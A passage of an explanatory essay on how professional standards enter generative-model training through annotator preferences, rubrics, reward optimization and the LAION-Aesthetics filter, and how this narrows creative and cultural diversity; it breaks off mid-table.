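# Professional standards as AI reward targets and the narrowing of creative and cultural diversity

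## How a profession's judgment becomes a training reward

Generative models are programs that produce text, images or other media on request. Developers first train them on very large collections of existing work, then tune them to produce results that people like. Tuning needs a measure of quality, but a picture or a poem has no answer key, so developers ask people to compare outputs and use those comparisons as the measure. Some of these people are professionals, and others have passed a test that professionals set.

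Suppose trained artists decide which of two pictures is better, and a developer tunes an image model on millions of these choices. The tuning makes the model less likely to produce pictures the artists would not have chosen, though no rule forbids them. The details of the training determine how much less likely these pictures become and whether a user can still get one by asking.

Real systems come close to this case. In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) trained a program to score images using 1.17 million comparisons. Some came from users of the image generator Midjourney, and others from annotators who first had to match professional artists' judgments. The team used the scores to pick the best of several finished pictures, without changing the generator. According to Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, however, Midjourney and most other popular image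 generators show users several pictures and fine-tune their models on the ones users select.

A professional canon is the body of exemplary works and rules of craft that a profession teaches, rewards and uses to judge newcomers. For photographers it might include prize-winning pictures and rules about light and composition, and for novelists, the stories that writing programs assign. A canon is useful within the profession, and a newcomer who dislikes it can leave. But if a chatbot is trained to follow that canon, its standards also shape what the chatbot writes for people who never joined the profession, such as someone who asks for a wedding poem.

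### From pairs of outputs to a tuned model

The process starts with a base model, which has learned to predict data but has not yet been tuned to follow instructions or please people. Lambert prompts one such model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It gives the right name, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a convention on plant breeding. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model, answers in two sentences and stops. All the tuning done after the base model is called post-training.

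InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, remains the standard illustration. Its makers at OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired 40 contractors on the strength of a screening test and then went through these steps:

1. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained the base model GPT-3 to imitate them. This dataset held about 13,000 prompts.
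2. Models produced several answers to the same prompt, and the contractors ranked them. This dataset held about 33,000 prompts.
3. The team fitted a reward model to the rankings. A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number; the fitting raises the number for answers that annotators preferred and lowers it for those they passed over.
4. The language model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the language model so that high-scoring answers became more probable. This last stage used no human labels at all.

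For images the sequence is much the same, with two pictures made from one prompt in place of two answers.

Developers mostly use four methods in post-training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example answers, as in the first step above. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains it to score higher on a reward model built from human preferences. Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective as RLHF but trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) scores answers with an automatic check, such as whether the result of a sum is right. A profession's canon can easily influence training when people supply the examples or preferences, but much less easily when the reward depends on whether a sum is right.

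The reward model learns very little of what the annotator knew. Some teams let annotators rate on an eight-point scale how strongly they prefer one answer, but Lambert notes that training still reduces the rating to better or worse. The preferred answer need not be good, only better than the other. Lambert prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, from two different chatbots, and asks which is better. An annotator may have an excellent reason for choosing one, such as tired rhymes in the other, but the reward model never receives that reason. It learns from the pattern across thousands of choices. If the annotators all learned their craft in similar places, the pattern will reflect that schooling, and the reward model will apply it to kinds of work that none of them ever compared.

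### Where a canon can enter

There are at least six points in this process at which a profession's standard can get in, or gain strength once it is in.

- Recruitment: Ouyang and colleagues write that they aligned InstructGPT to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and not to human values in some broader sense.
- The test annotators must pass: *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the method, describes screening that keeps only those labelers who agree closely with experts.
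- Written rubrics: *Autorubric* (2026) turns lists of yes-or-no criteria, which experts curated at an average of about seven per prompt, into a score for reinforcement learning.
- Averaging of votes: in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), taking the most common verdict of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.
- Deletion of disputed pairs: Ma and colleagues trained their image score only on those newly annotated pairs where confidence in the annotators' agreement exceeded 95%.
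- Filtering by score: the same team collected photographs from the internet, ran an automatic aesthetic score over them and kept the top 10% in each category as examples of high quality.

Rubrics can make taste look like fact. Lambert reproduces one for a request to a museum curator to suggest five obscure artifacts for an exhibition. Some items only require counting, such as whether the answer names exactly five artifacts. Others assess whether the language is engaging or whether the style and format are consistent. These are conventions of one kind of professional prose, but they earn points in the same way as the count. Experts don't have to write the rubrics, either. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), which deals with medicine and science, a language model wrote rubrics of 7 to 20 items from reference answers, so the standard comes partly from those answers and partly from the model's own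 tendencies.

Instructions to annotators work in a similar way. In *Autocompleting inequality*, Zajko (2025) studies them as texts that standardize judgment across a scattered workforce. The instructions for InstructGPT ran to 16 pages. Such instructions still leave much unsaid. Citing earlier research on data work, Zajko reports that workers come to understand an "accurate" label as one that matches their superiors' preferences. So if the people who check annotators' work hold to a profession's canon, hiring annotators from outside that profession does not by itself keep the canon out.

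Unlike the other four, averaging and deletion only strengthen whichever taste most of the annotators already have. For example, if six people in ten prefer soft light in a portrait and the other four prefer hard light, a randomly chosen annotator picks soft light 60% of the time. The majority of nine annotators picks it about 73% of the time, and the majority of nineteen about 81%. If the team keeps only the pairs on which all nine agree, it discards roughly 99% of the data. Soft light wins in about 97% of the remaining pairs, so the preference of four people in ten has almost disappeared from the data before optimization begins.

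Deleting disputed pairs can still be justified, because some disagreement is carelessness, and a reward model that learns from careless clicks is worse for everybody. Ma and colleagues present their higher rate of agreement (76.5% on average, against 59.9% in the dataset they built on) as a mark of reliability. But disagreement about open-ended work often has other causes. In *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), 25 people judged each item in a set of answers to open-ended requests, and they frequently split between answers of comparable quality. Existing reward models also tracked human ratings less well on the answers that divided people. A rule that drops disputed pairs will therefore tend to drop the ones where tastes differ.

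Even where a profession's canon has clearly shaped the reward, it may not be the cause of narrow outputs. The optimizer may have turned a mild preference into a near certainty, as it would with any preference. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) point out in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that standard methods can amplify a slight majority among annotators into a strong preference for the majority's view. Alternatively, the base model may have learned the narrow pattern from its original training data, before any annotator saw an output. The cause matters because new annotators would help against a narrow standard but would do little about an optimizer that sharpens whatever standard it receives.

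### Four kinds of diversity

"Diversity" in this literature can mean at least four things, and a finding about one of them does not carry over to the rest.

Jiang and colleagues measured how much a single model's answers to the same request vary. They asked each of 25 models for 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests, then scored how similar the answers were on a scale where unrelated answers score between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8.

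If each model had a single style but those styles differed, users could still find variety by switching models. However, Jiang and colleagues found average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between different models' answers. Asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

People's work can be more or less varied than the output of the model they use. They can rewrite what a repetitive model gives them or ask it for quite different things, while a model with varied output could still pull a whole population of writers towards its range. Only a comparison of people's finished work can show whether using a model makes that work more alike. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) cites experiments in which people who wrote or brainstormed with a model produced more similar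 content.

Variety among cultures is the hardest of the four kinds to detect with a similarity score, because a model might produce a thousand very different pictures that all follow the conventions of one tradition. Dierking and colleagues studied it through values, using questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, for example one individualist and one collectivist. They trained models to favor one side. Under supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the models soon gave the favored answer to nearly all new questions, including those on topics left out of the training.

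That experiment also separates a model's default from its steerability, meaning how far a user can move it away from the default by asking. A narrow default can be harmless if the model remains steerable. For example, an assistant may reasonably suggest a recipe with meat, so long as it changes the recipe on learning that the user is vegan. But as training went on, the models also became worse at taking the other side when the prompt told them to. Real post-training mixes many objectives and is seldom so one-sided, so the result shows that such pressure can reduce steerability, but not how much it has done so in any product. For the kinds of pictures the artists rejected, a loss of steerability is still more worrying than a narrow default, because a user cannot make up for it by asking.

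### How researchers measure similarity

The simplest measures count the different words and short phrases in several answers to one prompt, with a correction for length because longer texts contain more different phrases by chance. Low overlap between the answers means their wording is varied.

Texts can differ in wording but not in content, so most studies also use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a program computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual similarity score, the cosine, treats each list as an arrow. It is 1 when two arrows point the same way and near 0 when the texts are unrelated. Word-level and embedding measures can give opposite results when a model's wording becomes more varied but its content becomes more similar. On short-story prompts, Karouzos and colleagues found that post-training raised one model's word-level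 variety from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average distance between its embeddings fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

A third measure is the effective number of distinct outputs, which is the number of equally common types that would give the same spread. Four types at 25% each give an effective number of 4. Four types at 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give about 1.2, which is closer to a user's experience than a count of four. The Vendi score applies the same idea to embeddings, so nobody has to sort the outputs into types by hand. For 16 outputs, it ranges from 1 when all are identical to 16 when all are unrelated.

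In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models and labeled what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers. The effective number of comparisons was 6.2 across all answers, but some models gave several metaphors in one answer. Among answers that gave only one, the effective number was 1.9.

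Schaeffer and colleagues object mainly to the baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared answers to the same request with answers to different requests, and almost any two answers on one topic will look similar by that standard. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Those pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. This shrinks the original finding but does not remove it, since the original pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often.

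Neither team has a human baseline. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and a group of human writers might use the comparison nearly as often as the models do. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowdsourced answers but set it aside because they suspected that a language model had written most of them.

### When less variety is an improvement

A fall in any of these measures of diversity may be an improvement. Developers tune models to make bad answers rare, and bad answers are varied. A model that stops making mistakes will therefore score as less diverse, even if it still gives the full range of answers people wanted.

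Karouzos and colleagues tried to separate the loss of variety among correct answers from the removal of wrong ones. They drew 16 answers to each prompt from several versions of the open model Olmo 3, from before and after post-training. On six tasks with checkable answers, they measured the variety of all the answers and then of the correct ones alone. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, less than a tenth of the lost variety was among correct programs, and the rest came from the removal of errors. The share lost among correct answers was 57–64% on mathematics problems and 83% on IFEval, where an answer must follow instructions about its form. So those who call the loss harmful and those who call it quality control are both partly right, to a degree that depends on the task.

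This method needs a way to tell which answers are correct, and there is none for pictures and stories. Someone has to decide which of the vanished outputs were mistakes, and that decision depends on a standard. Nearly everyone would count a hand with six fingers as an error in an ordinary portrait. Only people who have learned to place the subject a third of the way across the frame would count a centered one as an error. If those people made the choices used to train the reward model, it may well give both pictures lower scores, and the scores do not show whether the problem was the hand or the composition.

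## Why optimizing a reward reduces variety

To tune a model on human choices, a developer has to turn the choices into scores and then decide how much the model may change to raise its score. Together, the standard formulas for these two steps explain how a mild preference among annotators can become a near certainty in the output, even if nobody wanted that.

### Turning choices into a reward

The usual formula for the first step is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each output y a score r(y), its reward, and assumes that the chance of an annotator preferring output A to output B depends only on the gap between their scores:

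P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

Here exp is the exponential function. A gap of zero means a 50% chance, and the chance approaches 100% as the gap grows. The gap equals the natural logarithm of the odds. If 60% of annotators prefer style A to style B, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, so the reward gap is ln(1.5), about 0.405. Fitting a reward model means adjusting its scores until the predicted chances match the annotators' choices as closely as possible.

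Nothing has narrowed at this point. Anyone who knows the gap of 0.405 can recover the 60–40 split from it.

### The training objective and its optimum

In the second step, the developer trains the model to raise its average reward, less a KL penalty, which charges the model for moving away from the distribution it started with. For a single prompt, training tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

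J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / π₀(y)]

The symbol Σ means a sum over all possible outputs. π(y) is the probability that the model being tuned gives output y, and π₀(y) is the probability that it gave y before this training. The first sum is therefore the average reward. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The weight β sets how strongly this divergence counts against the reward.

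The distribution that maximizes J is the starting probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled:

q(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all outputs, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof takes two lines. Solving the formula for the reward gives r(y) = β ln[q(y)/π₀(y)] + β ln Z. With this in place of r(y) in J, the terms containing π₀ cancel:

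J(π) = β ln Z − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / q(y)]

The first term does not depend on π. The sum is the KL divergence between π and q, which is zero when π equals q and positive otherwise, so J is highest when they are equal. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same optimum.

Suppose a model starts out equally likely to write in style A or style B, and 60% of annotators prefer A. The starting probabilities cancel, so the odds of A in the tuned model are exp(0.405/β), or 1.5^(1/β). At β = 1, the model writes A 60% of the time, matching the share of annotators who prefer it. At β = 0.1, the odds are 1.5^10, or about 58, and the model writes A about 98% of the time. The effective number of styles, the measure of spread introduced earlier, falls from 1.96 at β = 1 to 1.09 at β = 0.1.

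| Annotators who prefer A | Share of A at β = 1 | at β = 0.5 | at β = 0.1 | at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 52% | 54% | 69% | 99.97% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) state this as a general proposition in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. If a share p of annotators prefers one of two outputs, the optimum gives that output a probability proportional to π₀(y) · p^(1/β). They report that developers typically choose β between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises p to a power between 10 and 100. The proposition assumes two outputs, a Bradley-Terry reward that fits the annotators exactly, and training that reaches the optimum. The effect of β also depends on the scale of the rewards, since multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β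 by ten.

Sharpening is sometimes useful because it suppresses random errors in the ratings, as deleting disputed pairs does. Slocum and colleagues trained on a dataset in which raters disagreed 37% of the time, and they note that much of this disagreement is probably random error. But sharpening suppresses minority tastes just as strongly as it suppresses errors.

### Does the KL penalty cause the collapse or prevent it?

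Researchers call it mode collapse when a model's outputs concentrate on a few types even though many others would be acceptable. They disagree, at least in their papers' titles and abstracts, about the KL penalty's role in it.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a proof that the penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof shows only that any output with a nonzero starting probability keeps a nonzero probability at the optimum, because exp(r/β) is never zero. That probability can still be tiny. With 60% support for A and β = 0.01, the odds of getting style B are about 1 in 400 quadrillion, so in practice no user will see it.

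Slocum and colleagues, by contrast, attribute the loss of diversity to the KL penalty, which both rewards variety and holds the model close to its starting distribution. A single weight, β, controls both effects, so a developer who lowers β to let the model move further from its starting habits also lowers the reward for variety. With no penalty at all, the optimum would be to give only the highest-scoring output. Slocum and colleagues propose an objective that weights the two effects separately.

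Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the pressure to the other half of the objective, maximizing average reward. The average multiplies each output's reward by the output's current probability. In their idealized model of training, an output slightly more common than an equally good rival therefore gets a larger boost at each step, which makes it more common still. On this account, the KL penalty only opposes that pressure. This seems the better description, and it fits the formula, where a larger penalty weight β always brings the optimum closer to the starting distribution. Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, notes that developers of reasoning models often dropped the penalty altogether to improve learning.

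The most precise account of when the optimum collapses comes from GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. Z is the same for every output, so it drops out of any comparison between two of them:

ln[q(A) / q(B)] = ln[π₀(A) / π₀(B)] + [r(A) − r(B)] / β

If A and B start out equally likely, their ratio after training depends only on the reward gap divided by β. GX-Chen and colleagues give the example of a gap of 0.1 with β = 0.001, a setting they describe as common, which makes the higher-reward output more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. If the rewards are equal, the second term is zero and the two outputs keep their starting ratio, whatever the value of β. Correct answers usually have equal rewards in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where every correct answer earns 1 and every wrong answer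 0. A correct but unusual answer therefore stays as rare, relative to the usual correct answer, as it was before training.

When both the rewards and the starting probabilities differ, the output that the tuned model favors depends on β. In one of the paper's examples, a common output has a reward of 0.75 and a starting probability of about 1.7%, and a rarer output has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of about 0.26%. The tuned model favors the common output when β is above 0.13 and the rarer one when β is below it. Near 0.13, it gives both similar probabilities. The title therefore overstates the case a little, because the objective can have a varied optimum, but only when β, the rewards and the starting probabilities happen to balance.

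GX-Chen and colleagues also tested this on a language model with 3 billion parameters, which they trained to produce either a 1 or a 2, with the same reward for both. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs settled on a single answer, mostly 1, which the starting model already favored. The formula predicts this only if the starting model produced one of the two numbers almost every time. Otherwise, the runs lost more variety than their optimum called for, as expected from the feedback that Sinha and colleagues describe.

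The loss was much smaller on more realistic requests. GX-Chen and colleagues trained another small model on chatbot conversations, using a reward model, and tested it on creative requests. Two common reinforcement learning algorithms raised the training reward from 10.9 to 14.8 and 15.6. The embedding-based measure of diversity fell from 0.220 to about 0.19, the number of distinct kinds of answer hardly changed, and the variety of wording increased. Real training runs stop long before the optimum, and written answers can vary in many ways that the reward model scores about equally. The formula therefore shows which way training pushes a model, but it is a poor guide to how far a given product has moved.

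### Typicality bias

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that annotators prefer text partly because it is familiar, a tendency they call typicality bias. They draw on psychological research showing that people like things more after repeated exposure and judge text that is easy to read to be truer and better.

A base model's probabilities are a convenient measure of familiarity because the model has learned to predict a vast quantity of ordinary text. Zhang and colleagues therefore write the reward as true quality plus α ln π₀(y), where α is the strength of the bias. In the formula for the optimum, exp(α ln π₀(y)/β) equals π₀(y) to the power α/β. The formula already contains a factor of π₀(y), so the bias raises the starting distribution to the power 1 + α/β.

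If a base model writes in two equally good styles 70% and 30% of the time, and α equals β, the power is 2. The shares become proportional to 0.49 and 0.09, so the more common style rises to about 84%. Without the bias, the shares would have stayed at 70% and 30%. The effect therefore matters most for requests with many equally good answers, such as a joke or a short story, because the reward then favors the more familiar ones.

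*Verbalized Sampling* estimates α using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. The team took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, and checked whether the answer to which a base model gave a higher probability was also rated more helpful. The estimated α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 with GLM 4.5 Base, each with a margin of about 0.07. When one answer was more typical than the other by one standard deviation, its odds of being rated more helpful were 1.42 to 1.47 times as high. An analysis of all 28,283 pairs, adjusted for correctness, gave slightly lower α values of 0.46 to 0.49.

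Putting 0.57 straight into the power 1 + α/β, which would give 6.7 at β = 0.1, would be a mistake because the team measured typicality as an average per token (a word or part of a word), while π₀(y) is the probability of the whole text. The odds are safer to use. At β = 0.1, odds of 1.42 are raised to the tenth power, so the optimum still strongly favors the more typical of two such answers, by an extra factor of about 33.

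It is less certain that the raters were responding to familiarity. One of two equally correct answers can be clearer or better organized, and a base model may well give clear prose a higher probability, so part of α could be a preference for good writing. A second test has the same weakness. Across five base models and four preference datasets, the models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in about 52% to 62% of pairs, and in one dataset GPT-4, not people, had chosen the preferred answers.

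None of these datasets consists of professional judgments about art or fiction. Professionals might show less typicality bias, since many have learned to mark down clichés that casual readers enjoy. Or they might favor work that resembles what they studied, a different typicality bias that a base model's probabilities would measure badly.

### Annotators with different tastes

Reward models usually give each output one score, regardless of who is asking. Suppose again that 60% of choices favor style A. Every annotator might be nearly indifferent and pick A slightly more often than B, or 60% of them might firmly prefer A while 40% firmly prefer B. The reward gap is 0.405 in both cases, and at β = 0.1 the tuned model writes A about 98% of the time. Nobody loses much if the annotators are nearly indifferent, but if they are firmly divided, the model almost never gives 40% of them what they want.

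*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan et al., 2023) calls this the problem of hidden context, meaning that the data the reward model receives leaves out something that affects the annotators' choices, here their own taste. It proposes that reward models estimate a range of values for each output instead of one score. A wide range would be a sign to the developer that annotators may be judging by different standards.

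Pooling can also produce a winner that most annotators would not have chosen. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) report in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that combining annotators with different criteria amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter ranks the options and an option gets a point for every rival ranked below it. Suppose 100 annotators compare three prose styles. Fifty-five rank them spare, warm, ornate, and the other 45 rank them warm, ornate, spare. Spare gets 110 points, warm 145 and ornate 45. Warm gets the highest reward although 55 of the 100 prefer spare, because nobody ranks warm last. Tuning then sharpens the result, and the default becomes a style that few people object to. Such splits may be rarer on a panel drawn from a single profession, but only because the panel leaves out people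 with other tastes.

### What reward models inherit

The base model enters the formula through π₀, and it can also influence the reward. Developers usually make a reward model by training an existing language model further on annotators' choices, so the reward model starts with the associations that language model already had.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, looked for these associations in 10 leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. Half of their 54 prompts were positive, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and half were negative. For each prompt, the reward model scored every entry in its vocabulary as a one-word answer. The researchers then compared the ranks of words from a list that psychologists use to study agency, which covers individual achievement (success,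 ability, freedom), and communion, which covers relationships (love, family, friendship).

On positive prompts, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On negative prompts, the pattern reversed. The differences were medium-sized, with a Cohen's d (the gap between two averages in standard deviations) of 0.40 to 0.43. The ten highest-scoring words included, on average, five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, and 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for the Llama-based models. When one developer trained a Gemma-based and a Llama-based reward model on the same preference data, the Gemma-based model scored "Love" highest and the Llama-based model scored "Freedom" highest.

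The team found the same split in the probabilities of the underlying language models, including the versions that had not been tuned. To rule out other explanations, they trained their own reward models on a small Llama and a small Gemma, with identical data and settings. In a run with about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed about the same. In other runs they varied the amount of data, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs to remove most of the difference between Llama and Gemma. Models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs.

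These tests used one-word answers, and the reward models the team trained itself were small. A preference for "Love" over "Freedom" is also quite different from a preference for one kind of short story. Still, the controlled runs are good evidence that a reward model's scores reflect more than its annotators' views. The problem is likely to be worst where expert judgments are expensive and a team can afford only a few thousand. A reward model presented as reflecting a profession's standards may then get many of its preferences from the base model.

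### Imitation has a different optimum

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to match the distribution of its examples, so the sharpening formula does not apply. If 60% of the examples are in style A, a perfectly trained model writes in style A 60% of the time.

Skobelev and colleagues tested how close real models come to this. For each prompt, they measured the similarity between two independent answers from a model and divided it by the similarity between two human answers. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers are less varied than people's. They started with four small post-trained models. On programming problems, the ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64, so some of the models were more varied than human programmers. On survey questions, three of the four were less varied than people, with ratios of 1.6 to 2.9. As the team fine-tuned the models on more human answers, the ratios moved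 towards 1 from both sides.

So not all language models collapse, even after tuning, and a model can also be too varied. But the remedy depends on the examples, since a model that imitates thousands of stories from a single writing program will, at best, become as varied as that program. Skobelev and colleagues also note that more data does not remove the effects of optimizing a reward, because they are part of the optimum.

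### Three causes with the same result

A model may write in one style 98% of the time because the standard is narrow, because the optimizer amplified a modest preference, or because the model inherited habits from earlier training. These causes correspond to r, 1/β and π₀ in the formula, although Christian and colleagues' results show that inherited habits can also enter through r.

A developer can tell which cause is responsible by repeating the training with new annotators, but not from the output alone. The last column below gives the share of style A after this retraining if 60% of the new annotators prefer style B.

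| Cause | Annotators who prefer A | Starting share of A | β | Share of A after tuning | Share of A with the new panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow standard | 98% | 50% | 1 | 98% | 40% |
| Sharpening | 60% | 50% | 0.1 | 98% | 2% |
| Inheritance | 50% | 98% | 1 | 98% | 97% |

The new panel restores the variety only if the cause was a narrow standard. If the cause was inheritance, the developer would need a different base model or a reward that favors rare styles. If it was sharpening, the new panel replaces one near-uniform default with another, and only a change to the optimization would bring both styles back. Developers rarely publish experiments like this, so the evidence for most real systems is indirect, such as how the model changed after tuning or what its reward model scores highly. Often more than one cause is present.

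## Photography contest scores as a filter for image training data

The choice of training data can introduce a standard into a model before anyone tunes it. In 2022 the developers of Stable Diffusion, one of the first widely used image generators, trained it largely on web pictures that a small program, the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, had scored as attractive. Most of the pictures used to train that program came from an online photography contest. The contest's standard therefore entered the formula for the tuned model through the starting distribution π₀.

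### How the predictor works

LAION is a non-profit that Christoph Schuhmann, a German high school teacher, founded in 2021 to build open datasets. Its LAION-5B dataset lists 5.86 billion web images with their captions. That is far too many for people to rate, so Schuhmann trained small models to predict how people would rate an image from 1 to 10 when asked how much they liked it (Schuhmann, 2022, *LAION-Aesthetics*).

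The predictor does not work from the picture itself but from its CLIP embedding. CLIP is an OpenAI model that computes embeddings for pictures as well as texts, so that a picture and a fitting caption have similar ones. The version Schuhmann used gives 768 numbers for each picture. In a published copy of the predictor's code, *aesthetic_scorer.py*, five layers of arithmetic reduce them to one score. None of the layers contains a nonlinear step, so together they amount to a single weighted sum:

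score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₆₈x₇₆₈

The x's are the CLIP numbers, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. A given change in one CLIP number moves the score by the same amount whatever the other numbers are. The predictor therefore can't score landscapes by one standard and abstract paintings by another, except where CLIP's numbers already combine subject and style.

Schuhmann made several choices according to his taste. He reports that some nonlinear versions predicted the ratings slightly more accurately, but he kept the linear one because he preferred its ranking of LAION's pictures. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues reconstructed the predictor's history from code, posts and an unlisted video in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026). In the video, Schuhmann explains that he included each set of ratings once in the training data because that suited his "subjective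 taste". He also invited others to try different designs and larger datasets.

### Who supplied the ratings

The ratings came from three datasets. Taylor and colleagues give these figures:

| Dataset | Pictures | Share of pictures | Average ratings per picture | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Visual Analysis (AVA) | 255,530 contest photographs | 60% | 210 | Members of the contest site DPChallenge |
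| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions (SAC) | 146,372 AI-generated images | 34% | 1.2 | 294 AI enthusiasts |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 web images | 6% | 1.5 | 18 volunteers |

AVA supplied more than 99% of the votes but only 60% of the pictures. Because training used one average score per picture, one enthusiast's rating of a generated image counted about as much as the combined ratings of about 210 contest voters on a photograph. In SAC, the 50 most active volunteers gave 87.4% of the ratings. According to its documentation, they were mostly Western and tended to prefer fantasy and science. Schuhmann added LAION-Logos to improve the scoring of images that contain text.

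Members of the photography contest site DPChallenge submit photographs on a set theme, such as "Skyscape", and rate one another's entries from 1 to 10. The three entries with the highest averages win ribbons. The skyscape contest drew 136 entries and about 16,000 votes. *Discovering beautiful attributes for aesthetic image analysis* (Marchesotti, Murray and Perronnin, 2014) describes the voters as amateur and professional photographers and reports that 77% of the comments members left on the photographs contained at least one technical term, such as "exposure" or "lighting". Anyone can join the site, but its members judge by rules of craft that photographers teach one another, so their scores come close to reflecting a professional canon.

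### From scores to training data

Schuhmann ran the predictor over the 2.37 billion LAION-5B images with English captions and published subsets at several cutoffs. About 1.2 billion scored at least 4.5, 600 million at least 5, 12 million at least 6 and 625,000 at least 6.5.

CompVis, the research group that released the first versions of Stable Diffusion, began training without the aesthetic filter. It ran 237,000 steps on the English-captioned images and 194,000 on a high-resolution subset. It then ran 515,000 steps on images that scored above 5, measured at least 512 by 512 pixels and probably had no watermark. It trained a further version for another 195,000 steps on the same filtered set.

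The cutoff of 5 kept about a quarter of the English-captioned images. In its notes on an earlier version of the predictor, LAION judged from samples that everything above 5 was good and that pictures below 5 were of limited use for training image generators. About 43% of the English-captioned images scored above 5 with that version, so the same cutoff was much stricter after Schuhmann retrained the predictor.

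Filtering narrows a model differently from optimizing a reward. A picture that scores 5.1 and one that scores 7 both stay in the data, so filtering doesn't push the model from the first towards the second. A style's share of the data shrinks if its pictures pass the filter at a lower rate than pictures overall. If a style makes up 10% of the web images but only 5% of its pictures pass, compared with 25% of all pictures, its share of the filtered data is 2%. A generator that matched the filtered data perfectly would produce that style 2% of the time.

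### What the averages left out

The AVA dataset contains more information than the predictor used, because it keeps the full spread of votes for every photograph. In *AVA*, Murray, Marchesotti and Perronnin (2012) compared photographs with similar averages by eye. They found that those with widely spread votes tended to have unconventional subjects or techniques, while those with closely grouped votes tended to be conventional. One of their examples, an entry for the theme "Faceless", averaged 5.46 with a variance of 5.27. Many voters thought it was funny, and others may have found it rude.

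If half the voters give a photograph 3 and the other half give it 8, it averages 5.5. So does a photograph that half the voters rate 5 and half rate 6. The predictor receives the same target for both, even though half the voters love the first. Averaging also makes it harder for a divisive photograph to score highly. If 30% of voters give a photograph 3, the other 70% must give it an average of 8 for it to reach 6.5.

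Murray and colleagues found that some unconventional photographs did well, and that votes were more spread out for photographs averaging above 6.6 than for those averaging around 5. A predictor trained on average scores gets no information about how much voters disagreed, but this alone does not show how many unconventional pictures a filter removes.

Voters also compared each photograph with other entries on the same theme, while the predictor scores it without knowing the theme. Entries on gloomy themes received lower votes, averaging 4.79 for "Despair", 4.80 for "Fear" and 4.82 for "Pain", against 5.64 for "Skyscape". This did not affect who won each contest, but a model trained on the raw averages can learn to rate sad pictures as worse. If it reproduced these votes, the average entry for "Despair" would fall below the cutoff for Stable Diffusion's filtered data.

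### The predictor in a museum

Taylor and colleagues tested the predictor on three collections: the roughly 1.2 billion web images it had scored at 4.5 or above, 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art, and 81,444 images from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of mostly Western modern art. They focused on images scoring at least 6.5, a level researchers often use to define high quality.

Only 177 of the museum's images reached the cutoff score. They included 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 26 watercolors and 15 photographs. Eleven of the 19 departments had none. The table shows some of the departments.

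| Museum department | Images | Median score | Scored 6 or more | Scored 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
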